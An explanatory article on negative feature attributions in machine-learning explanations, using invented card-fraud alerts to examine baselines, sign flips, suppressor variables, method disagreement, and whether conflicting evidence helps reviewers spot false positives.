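# Negative feature attributions and false positives: should users see the features that count against a prediction?

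## What is a negative feature attribution, and what has it to do with false positives?

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input raised or lowered a machine-learning model's output in a single case, compared with a reference point called the baseline. Suppose a bank's fraud model scores a card payment. An explanation tool might give +2.4 to the use of a new device and −0.9 to the customer's long history with the bank. The −0.9 is a negative attribution because the customer's history lowered the fraud score.

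Negative attributions matter most when the model flags a payment despite them. The payment may be legitimate, which would make the alarm a false positive, and someone at the bank has to check. Some explanation tools show that person the negative attribution of −0.9, while others show only the features that raised the score.

### From a score to an alert

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. Most classifiers first compute a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that the case belongs to the class of interest. Somebody has to choose a decision threshold, and cases that score above it count as positives. Google's course page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

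An email in that folder is a true positive if it is spam and a false positive if it is legitimate. Raising the threshold generally reduces the number of both, so the right setting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how rare the class is. Google advises against a threshold of 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when the classes are very unequal in size, for instance when only 0.01% of emails are spam.

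Fraud is rare in the same way, and rarity alone produces false alarms. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 90% of the frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 frauds and 999 honest payments. In American Banker's *Inside FIS' use of AI to weed out false-positive card fraud alerts*, the bank technology provider FIS said that even the best card-fraud tools generate many false alarms and extra work for banks. FIS sells a remedy, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but its claim is consistent with the arithmetic.

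Banks therefore seldom let the model decide alone. A positive prediction becomes an alert, which goes to a human reviewer. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested an explanation method called SHAP on this task. They define the reviewer's job as telling true positives from false ones, and describe two ways an explanation might help. The reviewer may see that a feature contributed a lot for a reason that seems wrong to her, which gives her grounds to doubt the alert. Or the explanation may direct her to a fact about the case that she would otherwise have missed. Neither requires the feature's attribution to be positive.

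### What the scores add up to

Many attribution methods are additive, which means that the scores and the baseline sum to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, write this as

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Here f(x) is the output for the case x, d is the number of features, φ₀ is the baseline and each φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. In SHAP the baseline is the model's average output, which is the best guess about a case before we know anything about it. Positive attributions raise the output from the baseline and negative ones lower it.

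For a yes/no classifier, it is convenient to add attributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative log-odds. A baseline of −3.0 means a probability of about 0.05. An attribution of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds of fraud, and an attribution of −0.9 multiplies them by about 0.41.

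A negative attribution does not imply a negative prediction, because the model can still flag a payment with several negative attributions if the positive ones outweigh them and the low baseline combined.

### How LIME obtains the scores

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME first represents the case as a list of recognisable components, such as the words of an email, each either present or absent. It then makes many altered copies (5,000 in one of the paper's timing runs) by deleting random subsets of the components, and runs the model on every copy. It gives copies more weight the closer they are to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted results, limiting the number of components to keep the list short. The coefficients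 of this linear model are the attributions. A negative coefficient means that, among copies close to the original, those that kept the component tended to score lower than comparable copies without it.

The opening illustration in the LIME paper includes a negative feature attribution. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME shows "sneeze" and "headache" in green as contributing to the prediction and "no fatigue" in red as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a doctor who sees these features can make an informed decision about whether to trust the prediction. This is the simplest argument for showing negative attributions, but the example is an illustration, not an experiment with doctors.

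### How SHAP obtains the scores

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its scores from game theory. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. His *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) describes a player's value as an unbiased measure of "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions of a classifier in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). According to the book chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, wide adoption came only after Lundberg and Lee's paper and its accompanying software. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a study of fraud review from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection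 company Feedzai, calls Shapley values the de facto standard for feature attribution now.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, compare the profit of a group with her and without her, do this for every group she could join, and take a weighted average of the differences. An employee whose arrival usually lowers the profit gets a negative share. For a model, the features are the employees and the output is the profit:

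φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all d features, S is any subset that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is how much the expected output changes when feature i is added to S. So the Shapley value is the average change a feature makes to the expected output when features are added one at a time in random order.

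Suppose a fraud model uses two features, a new device and a long customer history, and has an average output of −3.0 in log-odds. The expected output is −0.1 when only the new device is present, −3.4 when only the long history is present, and −1.5 when both are. If the device comes first, it adds 2.9 and the history then subtracts 1.4. If the history comes first, it subtracts 0.4 and the device then adds 1.9. Averaging over the two orders gives +2.4 for the device and −0.9 for the history, which add up to the full change from −3.0 to −1.5. The −0.9 is midway between −0.4 and −1.4, which differ because a long history lowers this model's score much more when the device is new.

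A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so the tool either substitutes a fixed value from a baseline case or averages the output over many values drawn from real data. Chen and colleagues warn that the choice of a fixed baseline heavily influences the scores, enough that the same feature of the same case can score zero under one coding of the data and −10 under another. Another obstacle is the number of subsets, which doubles with every feature. The fraud data in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study have 54 features, which makes about 18 quadrillion subsets. Practical tools either estimate the scores from a sample of subsets or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

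Despite this drawback, Shapley values are attractive because, as Lundberg and Lee prove, they are the only additive method with three properties. First, the scores sum exactly to the model's output. Second, a missing feature gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other features are present, that feature's score does not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or third property, so its scores may not add up to the model's output. However, with one particular choice of weights for the altered copies, and no penalty on the length of the list, LIME's regression returns the Shapley values.

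For a linear model the calculation becomes very short. If the output is b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and if one treats the features as independent of each other, then

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

which is weight × (value − average). Suppose that each year of customer history lowers the log-odds of fraud by 0.15 and that the average customer has been with the bank for four years. A customer of ten years gets −0.15 × (10 − 4) = −0.9. A customer of two years gets −0.15 × (2 − 4) = +0.3 from the very same weight. So the sign of an attribution comes from the weight and from the side of the average on which the case falls, and a reader cannot infer one from the other. (Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the baseline for this case as b. The sum only works if the baseline is the average output, which is b plus each weight times the average value of its feature.)

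### Two alerts with the same score

Alert A is the payment from the two-feature example with three more features: the merchant is foreign (+1.4), the amount is high (+0.8) and the customer often shops at this hour (−0.3). Alert B is another payment that the same model scored. Three of its features raised the output and the others contributed nothing. All the numbers are invented and are in log-odds.

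| | Alert A | Alert B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Largest positive score | +2.4 (new device) | +1.5 |
| Second largest | +1.4 (foreign merchant) | +1.2 |
| Third largest | +0.8 (amount) | +0.7 |
| Negative scores | −0.9 (long customer history), −0.3 (usual hour) | none |
| Total | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Probability of fraud | about 0.60 | about 0.60 |
| Sum of the three positive scores | 4.6 | 3.4 |

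With the threshold at 0.5, which corresponds to a total of zero, the model flags both. It also rates them equally likely to be fraud. If its probabilities match real frequencies, about four in ten alerts with this score are false positives.

If a reviewer's screen shows only the top three positive scores, Alert A looks more suspicious than Alert B, even though the correct prediction is 0.60 for both. A's positive scores add up to 4.6 and B's to 3.4. If she knows the baseline and does the sum herself, she gets the correct 0.60 for B but 0.83 for A. The scores on her screen are all accurate, but they leave out the 1.2 that counts against A.

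Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a different display rule, showing their reviewers a chart of the four features with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. For Alert A, that chart would include the customer history and leave out only the usual hour.

The positive-only display also makes the reviewer less likely to look into the customer's history, because nothing on the screen mentions it. The model has reduced that history to a number or two, but the reviewer may be able to open the account. She might find that the customer buys a new phone every other year and travels abroad each spring, which would explain the device and the merchant. Or she might find that somebody changed the address and the phone number last week, in which case the customer's ten good years are little evidence about whoever is making the payment now. Either finding would be more useful to her than the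 −0.9.

There is also a case against showing the negative score, because the model has already subtracted the 0.9 to reach 0.60. A reviewer who sees the score and lowers her own estimate of fraud counts the same fact twice, and she may dismiss a real fraud. The score also depends on the baseline, so a feature that lowered the output is not always evidence of an honest payment.

Or the −0.9 might change nothing, since the length of the customer relationship may already be on the reviewer's screen, next to the amount and the time. Whether showing the score helps her recognise a false positive, misleads her or makes no difference depends on what reviewers do with it, not just on the arithmetic. Weerts and colleagues and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues both measured reviewers' accuracy with and without Shapley charts, and neither team found a reliable improvement. But they varied whether people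 saw an explanation at all, or which version of the Shapley value it used. Neither team compared a chart that includes the negative scores with an otherwise identical chart without them.

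## When is a negative score evidence against the class, and when is it not?

A feature is evidence against fraud if it is rarer among fraudulent payments than among honest ones. A negative score shows only that the feature lowered the model's output compared with a baseline, which can happen even when the feature is no rarer among fraudulent payments. A reviewer who sees −0.9 next to "long customer history" will probably still take it as a reason to think the payment is honest.

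### A change of baseline can change the sign

Suppose a linear fraud model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of fraud for each payment a card has made today, and this card has made four. The score for the number of payments is weight × (value − average). If the tool compares the card with all cards, which average three payments a day, the score is 0.5 × (4 − 3) = +0.5. If it compares the card with business cards, which average six, the score is 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1.0. The predicted probability of fraud is the same either way, because the baseline output is 1.5 higher for business cards.

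Both scores are correct, but they use different baselines. The −1.0 means that four payments produce a lower output than six. It does not mean that four payments are evidence against fraud, since every additional payment raises the log-odds of fraud in this model. If the card belongs to a private customer, the comparison with business cards is barely relevant, and the negative score would reassure the reviewer without good reason.

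*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common baselines: an input of all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, or a purpose-built input such as a blurred copy of an image. With an all-zero baseline, a feature's score can have the same sign for every input. The two-year customer in the earlier example scored +0.3 for her history against the average customer. Against a baseline of zero years, she would get a negative score, and so would every other customer, including one who joined last month.

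Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the baseline along with the scores. A reviewer needs the baseline at least as much, because without it she has to guess what a minus sign is relative to. She can use a statement like "this lowered the score compared with the average card".

### A feature can raise a logit and still lower the probability

The sign also depends on which output the tool explains. A neural network with several classes usually computes a logit for each class and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

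p_y = exp(o_y) / Σ exp(o_k)

Here o_y is the logit of class y, and the sum runs over all classes k. Because the probabilities add up to one, a class can lose probability even when its logit rises, if the logits of other classes rise more.

Suppose a bank's model sorts payments into stolen card, hijacked account and honest. Without a login from a new device, the logits are 1, 1 and 0. With it, they are 1.5, 3 and 0. The login raises the logit for "stolen card" by 0.5 but lowers its probability from 0.42 to 0.18, because it raises the probability of a hijacked account from 0.42 to 0.79. A tool that explains logits therefore gives the login a positive score for "stolen card", and a tool that explains probabilities gives it a negative one. A reviewer who took the negative score as evidence that the payment is honest would be wrong, since the login lowers the probability that it is honest from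 0.16 to 0.04.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor. Their condition is

1 < exp(ξ_y) < E[exp(ξ_k)] over the classes k other than y

where ξ_y is the amount that the feature adds to the logit of class y. The average E weights each rival class by its share of the rivals' total probability before the feature arrives. The left inequality means that the feature raises the logit of y. The right one means that it raises the rivals' logits by more, on this weighted average.

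In the example, exp(0.5) is 1.65. "Hijacked account" has 73% of the rivals' probability and "honest" has 27%, so the rivals' weighted average is 0.73 × exp(2) + 0.27 × exp(0) = 5.67. The feature therefore multiplies the odds of "stolen card" by 1.65/5.67, or about 0.29.

Cai and colleagues prove that any feature that meets the condition gets a negative attribution for the probability of y, even though its attribution for the logit is positive. In the proof, they define a feature's attribution as the change in output when only that feature is removed from the full input, and they assume that it can be removed cleanly. Shapley values average such changes over many subsets of features, so the condition does not determine their sign.

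A fraud model with a single log-odds output avoids the rival-class problem, because removing one feature moves the log-odds and the probability in the same direction. But averaging over subsets can still give the two effects opposite signs. Suppose a feature raises the log-odds from −3.0 to −2.5 when it comes first and lowers them from 0 to −0.4 when it comes last. Its average effect is +0.05 in log-odds. In probability, the two changes are +0.03 and −0.10, so the average is about −0.035, and neither sign describes the feature well.

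Cai and colleagues also found indirect evidence that informative features can receive negative scores. They scored the pixels of images with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a straight path from a baseline image to the actual one. They then deleted the 90% of pixels with the highest scores, which tends to keep the negative ones, and retrained the model on what remained. On handwritten digits, the retrained model reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% after random deletion. In one picture of a "7", the pixels with negative scores formed a "1", a stroke that is part of the seven but is better evidence for a one.

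This evidence has limits. The gap was 79.5% to 63.3% on a second set of images and close to zero on a third. The deletion also depended on each image's class, so the pattern of surviving pixels could have revealed the class. Cai and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the deletion makes the surviving shared features more informative.

### A feature can correct another feature

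Suppose that a model has two inputs. The first, x₁, measures how far a customer's spending today exceeds her usual level. The second, x₂, measures how far everybody's spending does. Both are high before a holiday. Suppose also that fraud is exactly as common on busy shopping days as on quiet ones, so that x₂ by itself carries no information about fraud. In symbols,

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

where z is +1 for a fraud and −1 for an honest payment, and η is the seasonal effect, which averages zero. The best classifier is x₁ − x₂, because the seasonal effect cancels and leaves z. So x₂ gets a weight of −1, although it is unrelated to fraud.

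On a busy day with η = 2, a fraudulent payment has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. Against a baseline of zero for both, the scores are +3 for the customer's spending and −2 for the busy day, which add up to the correct total of +1. The −2 only subtracts the part of the +3 that is due to the busy day, but a reviewer who sees "busy shopping day: −2" may wrongly conclude that frauds are rarer on busy days.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, take the example from a 2014 paper by Haufe and others and extend it to noise that is only partly shared between the two features. If the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the weights of the best classifier are in the ratio

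1 : −c × s₁/s₂

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which they use in their illustrations, and a correlation of 0.8, the informative feature has a weight of 0.70 and the suppressor has a weight of −0.71. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude, even though the suppressor is unrelated to the class. If the correlation is negative, the suppressor's weight is positive, so its sign depends on how the noise in the two features is related, not on the class.

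Wilming and colleagues work out how a range of explanation methods treat this data, and most give the suppressor a nonzero score. In the experiments of an earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present. One remedy, from Haufe's paper, is to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example, the output equals z, which is independent of η, so the busy day gets zero. But the covariance is one number per feature for the whole model, so it cannot explain a single alert.

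The −2 is an error by the definition of Wilming and colleagues, who call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the class. But the model does use x₂ and would be less accurate without it, so anyone who wants to know how the model arrived at +1 needs the −2. The busy day is evidence against fraud only in combination with the amount. Once the reviewer knows that the customer spent a lot, learning that everybody did should make her less suspicious. A display that combined the two scores, as +1 for "spending, allowing for the season", would therefore mislead her less, but somebody has to find out which features belong together.

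### The sign does not show what would happen if the feature changed

People also mistakenly take a negative score to mean that more of the feature would lower the fraud score further. The card with four payments gets −1.0 when compared with business cards, but a fifth payment would raise its log-odds by 0.5. A reader who knows the baseline can recover this weight if the model is linear, because −1.0/(4 − 6) = 0.5, but generally cannot if the model is more flexible.

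*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if it is additive and its starting point is the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

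The theorem compares two ways the output might respond to small changes in one feature, such as rising and falling. It requires that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the case, with some of the baseline lying outside the range of interest. It also requires a kind of model flexible enough to combine either local response with different behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Under these conditions, for any rule that uses only the scores to decide between "rising" and "falling", the worst-case accuracy on rising models and the worst-case accuracy on falling models add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

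We can see why in a model whose only feature is the number of payments. Completeness requires the score at four payments to equal the output at four minus the average output over the baseline. If we change the output only for cards with twenty payments, the average changes, and this can shift the score at four payments to any value. The effect of a fifth payment stays the same. So a given score is compatible with any local response.

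The theorem does not show how common such models are. It limits what a reader can infer from scores that have both properties, as SHAP scores do. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as a proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues then ask how often the sign misleads in a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is random with a standard normal distribution. With n = 2, a case at x = 1, and a baseline on which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1, which is negative when a is below 2.5. The slope at the case is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. So for the roughly 30% of these models with a between 0.5 and 2.5, the score is negative even though increasing x would raise the output.

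Their general result is that the signs differ for between 25% and 50% of the models, but as stated it omits a condition on the average of x. If x averages 0.75 on the baseline instead of 0, and the average of x² stays the same, the signs differ for only about 4% of models.

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, with ten neural networks for each. For a sample of cases, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded which direction gave the higher output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Methods based only on the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

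The rule used in the experiments compared each score with a cutoff and ignored which side of the baseline the case was on. That rule would fail on a linear model too. So the experiments are good evidence against the usual reading of the sign, but weaker evidence about what a careful reader could learn from the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend rerunning the model with a feature changed to find out what the change would do, which is easy for one alert and one feature. The effect of a change matters most to a customer who wants to stop her payments being blocked. The reviewer needs to judge whether a past payment was honest, so misjudging that effect harms her less than a badly chosen baseline or a suppressor does.

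### How often do methods disagree on the sign?

If two methods give the same feature opposite signs, the reviewer is misreading at least one of them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) defines sign agreement as the share of the top few features in two explanations that appear in both with the same sign. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study covered six methods and four tasks, and the median correlation between two methods' feature rankings was below 0.5. The methods therefore disagreed a lot about which features matter most, but we can't tell from this correlation how often they gave a feature opposite signs.

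For some pairs of methods, we can calculate how often their signs disagree. One simple method uses the gradient, which is how fast the output rises as the feature increases. In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's weight. The sign of the Shapley value also depends on whether the feature is above or below its average, so the two methods give opposite signs whenever the feature is below average. If the feature has a symmetric distribution, that is half of all cases.

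Even two versions of the Shapley value can give the same feature different scores, because they differ in how they fill in a feature that the calculation leaves out. Suppose a model gives a weight of +2.0 to foreign payments and −0.5 to frequent travel, the two features have a correlation of 0.8, and a customer is one standard deviation above average on both. One version fills in the missing feature without regard to the other, which gives frequent travel a score of −0.5.

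The other version fills it in from similar customers. Given only that she travels often, the estimate for her foreign payments is 0.8 above average, and the output rises by 2.0 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1. If her foreign payments are already included, the output already reflects an estimate that she travels often, so adding her actual travel lowers it by 0.1. The average of +1.1 and −0.1 is +0.5. Frequent travel therefore scores −0.5 in the first version and +0.5 in this one, for the same customer, model and average output. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

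*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that methods disagree mostly because they measure different effects, and less because some are worse than others. The examples above fit that view. Sarpong and Commey go further and say that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on the properties one wants. That seems right for a researcher comparing methods in the abstract. But a reviewer wants to know whether this fact about the payment makes fraud less likely, and some of these scores are more useful than others for answering that. The −0.5 means that travel lowers the output for a given level of foreign payments, which is probably what she wants to know, since she can already see the foreign payments.

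### A sign can be right and still look wrong

Some negative scores reflect a real pattern in the data that the reader would not guess. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple models to tell one-star from five-star Amazon reviews in five product categories. In these models, the word "problems" counts towards a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" counts towards a negative review, because customers mention fit mostly when a part did not fit. "Minutes" is positive for car products, where reviewers describe installing a part in five minutes, and negative for pet products, where they describe a product breaking within minutes.

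These signs are right on average but can be wrong for a particular review. The models score each word separately, so "problems" pushes a review towards the positive class even when the customer wrote "problems with the battery". If that contributes to the model classifying a complaint as positive, the reader's intuition about the word is more accurate than the score.

Qu and colleagues also mention a medical case where a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated patients with asthma more intensively. Asthma is therefore evidence against death in the hospitals' records, but a doctor who sent a patient home for that reason could put her life at risk.

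Qu and colleagues tested whether people can make sense of such features by recruiting 300 participants online and splitting them evenly among six versions of an interface. For each of four puzzling words, participants judged whether it was positive or negative, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the last question was always yes, because the researchers had chosen only words whose removal made the model significantly worse.

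Without help, participants got the sign right 50% of the time. They got the sign right and accepted the word as strong evidence 25% of the time. Guessing would produce the same figures. The researchers had picked words that were hard to guess, so these results do not show that people misread half of all attributions.

The other five versions offered a pie chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews, a sample of 25 reviews of each kind, a list of typical phrases containing the word, or the pie chart with either the reviews or the phrases.

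| Help offered | More signs right? | More often right about the sign and the word's value as evidence? | More valid situations listed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Sample reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Typical phrases | yes | not quite (p = 0.056) | yes |
| Pie chart and reviews | yes | yes | no |
| Pie chart and phrases | yes | yes | yes |

"Yes" means a statistically significant improvement over no help. As expected, people who saw the pie chart did better on the question about the sign, because the chart nearly shows the answer. The situations they listed are a better test of understanding, and the pie chart alone did not help with those. It also did not lead participants to rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy, though both combinations did. None of the tools made people more confident in their judgements.

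Like the pie chart, a minus sign gives the direction without the reason, so people tend to supply a reason themselves. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Schuff and others highlighted random words in reviews as if they were predictive, and participants made up explanations for them. A fraud reviewer may do better, because she knows more about payments than these participants knew about word statistics. But she has to judge whether a particular prediction is wrong, a task the study didn't include.

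### When the simple reading holds

A negative score is evidence against the class in a model whose probabilities are accurate and whose features are independent of each other, both among frauds and among honest payments. The log-odds of fraud are then a constant plus one term for each feature. Each term is the logarithm of how many times more likely the observed value is in a fraud than in an honest payment.

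The usual hour in Alert A scored −0.3. Suppose 60% of honest payments and 40% of frauds take place at the customer's usual hours. The term is then log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 for a usual hour and +0.405 for an unusual one. Nearly all payments are honest, so the average term is 0.6 × (−0.405) + 0.4 × 0.405 = −0.081. The attribution is the term minus its average, −0.405 + 0.081 = −0.324, or about −0.3.

Subtracting the average could in principle flip a sign, but for a rare class like fraud, a negative score is normally still evidence against the class. Among honest payments, the terms of any informative feature average below zero, so a score can be negative only if the term itself is negative. A positive score is not always evidence of fraud, because a value that counts slightly against fraud can also get a small positive score.

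Real payment data seldom fully meet these conditions. In Alert A, for example, the size of the long customer history's effect depends on whether the calculation adds it before or after the new device. But it lowers the output in both orders, so the direction of its effect is stable. A tool could check that a feature's direction is stable before displaying a minus sign, and mark features whose effect changes direction.

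A bank can also check its interpretation of a negative score against past cases by counting how often the feature occurs among confirmed frauds and among confirmed honest payments. For the busy shopping day, the two shares would be equal, which would show that the −2 is a correction to another score. For "problems" in a product review, the same kind of count would show that the surprising sign is real. This check needs reliable labels, and counting one feature at a time misses evidence that exists only in combinations of features.

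## Can negative attributions tell a false positive from a true one?

A negative attribution can be real evidence against fraud without helping a reviewer find false positives, because real frauds have negative attributions too. For example, a thief can use a long-standing customer's card at that customer's usual hour. Negative attributions help only if they differ between false positives and true positives in a way that the fraud score does not already reflect.

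### Three ways an explanation could expose a false positive

An explanation might show strong evidence against the predicted class that other evidence outweighed. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that labelled a parachute as a balloon. The explanation map marks the orange fabric as evidence for a balloon and the ropes as evidence against one, because balloons have no ropes. Anyone can recognise the parachute from the picture alone, but a fraud reviewer has no picture, so she might benefit more from a pointer to the one fact that does not fit.

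An explanation might also show implausible evidence for the class. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an analysis of software that detects harmful comments, includes a sarcastic remark about a politician that the software wrongly classified as toxic. In some false positives, SHAP gives high scores to single words, such as swear words or political jargon, that are not toxic in context. A moderator can spot that mistake from the positive scores alone.

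Or the reviewer may know a fact that the model lacks. Suppose she phones the customer in Alert A, the payment with a fraud probability of 0.60, and the customer confirms that she has just bought a new phone. The +2.4 for the new device is then no longer a reason for suspicion, and subtracting it lowers the total from +0.4 to −2.0, a probability of about 0.12. This is approximate, because the effect of the device depends on the customer's history. A fact that undermines a positive score can therefore expose a false positive. If the reviewer instead finds that the bank merged two customers' records and that this customer joined last month, removing the −0.9 for a long history raises the probability to about 0.79. Undermining a negative score therefore makes the alert more credible.

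The tool needs to show negative scores only to reveal evidence that counted against the prediction but was outweighed. The case for showing them therefore depends mostly on whether, and how often, the model gives opposing evidence too little weight.

### What the fraud score already includes

There is a limit to what users can learn from outweighed evidence. The argument for this uses elementary probability, and none of the studies discussed here makes it in this form.

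Let X be everything the model receives about a payment, and let Y = 1 mean that the payment is fraudulent. Suppose that the model's score s is exactly the probability of fraud given X. The explanation tool computes its attributions a from the same X, so they contain no further information about the payment. Then

P(Y = 1 | s, a) = E[ P(Y = 1 | X) | s, a ] = E[ s | s, a ] = s

The first step averages over all payments with the same score and the same attributions. The second assumes that the score is the true probability. So among payments with a score of 0.60, fraud is exactly as common when there are large negative attributions as when there are none. A reviewer who lowers her estimate because of the negative attributions counts the same facts twice.

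Negative scores can therefore help the reviewer only if the model is wrong more often when the evidence conflicts, if she knows something the model does not, as in the phone call, or if she lacks or ignores the model's overall score. If her screen shows only "flagged", the negative scores give her some idea of how close the decision was, although a probability would do so more simply.

The first possibility can hold even if the bank's model is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the payments it scores at 0.60 turn out to be fraudulent. Suppose 1,000 payments have that score. Half have strong opposing evidence, and 250 of these are frauds. The other half have none, and 350 of these are frauds. The total is 600 frauds, so the model is calibrated at this score. But the right probability is 0.50 for the first half and 0.70 for the second, and a reviewer who knew this could use the negative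 scores to tell the two groups apart.

If the bank knows that payments with conflicting evidence are more often false alarms, it could also lower their scores to 0.50 itself and raise the others to 0.70. The negative attributions would then give no information beyond the new scores. If software can measure a pattern like this, that is at least as strong a reason to correct the model as to show people the attributions.

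*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) distinguishes calibration from ranking. A calibrated model may still be poor at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. We can test whether attributions help by measuring how much the AUC rises when we use them alongside the model's confidence.

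### Does conflicting evidence predict errors?

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, test this directly. They add up the positive scores of a case to get its support S⁺, add up the sizes of its negative scores to get its opposition S⁻, and define conflict as

C = 2 × min(S⁺, S⁻) / (S⁺ + S⁻)

Conflict is 0 if all the evidence points the same way and 1 if support and opposition are equal. In Alert A, support is 4.6 and opposition is 1.2, so conflict is 0.41. Alert B has the same fraud probability but no negative scores, so its conflict is 0.

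However, their theorems about confidence require the scores to add up to the distance from the decision threshold. The gap between the baseline and the threshold then counts as one more piece of evidence. This gap is −3.0 in both alerts, which makes the conflict 0.95 in A and 0.94 in B. For a rare class like fraud, the low baseline adds a lot of opposing evidence to every alert, so it can hide most of the difference between alerts.

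With this definition, conflict equals 1 − |N|/M, where N is support minus opposition and M is support plus opposition. Two alerts with the same score have the same N, so the one with more conflict has more opposition and, by the same amount, more support. Alert A has 1.2 more of each than Alert B. A reviewer who knows the score, the baseline and the sum of the positive attributions can therefore find the sum of the negative ones by subtraction. She needs to see the negative attributions only to learn which features they belong to.

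Opoku and Banahene also prove how much conflict can improve predictions of error. Among cases with the same confidence and other known measures, the error rate may still vary with conflict. The average of that variance is the largest possible reduction in mean squared error. In the example of 1,000 payments, the false-alarm rate is 0.5 in one half and 0.3 in the other. The variance is 0.01, so knowing the conflict lowers the mean squared error from 0.24 to 0.23. If the false-alarm rate were 0.4 in both halves, knowing the conflict would not improve the predictions, however much it varied.

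A simulation with 50 repetitions of 6,000 cases confirmed the theory. When confidence determined conflict, adding conflict as a predictor changed the AUC for predicting errors by a few millionths at most. When conflict varied independently and influenced the errors, adding it raised the AUC by 0.022.

On real data, conflict improved the ranking of errors on several tasks, even after accounting for the model's confidence and how evenly the attributions were spread. The largest gain was 0.144, on the Magic Telescope dataset, compared with 0.091 on a dataset of credit-card defaults. So attributions can add information about a model's errors beyond what its confidence provides.

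But in some of the finance tasks the direction was reversed, and confident predictions with little conflict were the riskier ones. In those tasks, a reviewer who had learned to doubt alerts with large negative scores would doubt the wrong alerts. Opoku and Banahene therefore propose checking the direction on held-out cases before using conflict to select cases for review. They also count all errors, including missed positives, so an improvement on their measure does not necessarily mean that false positives are easier to recognise.

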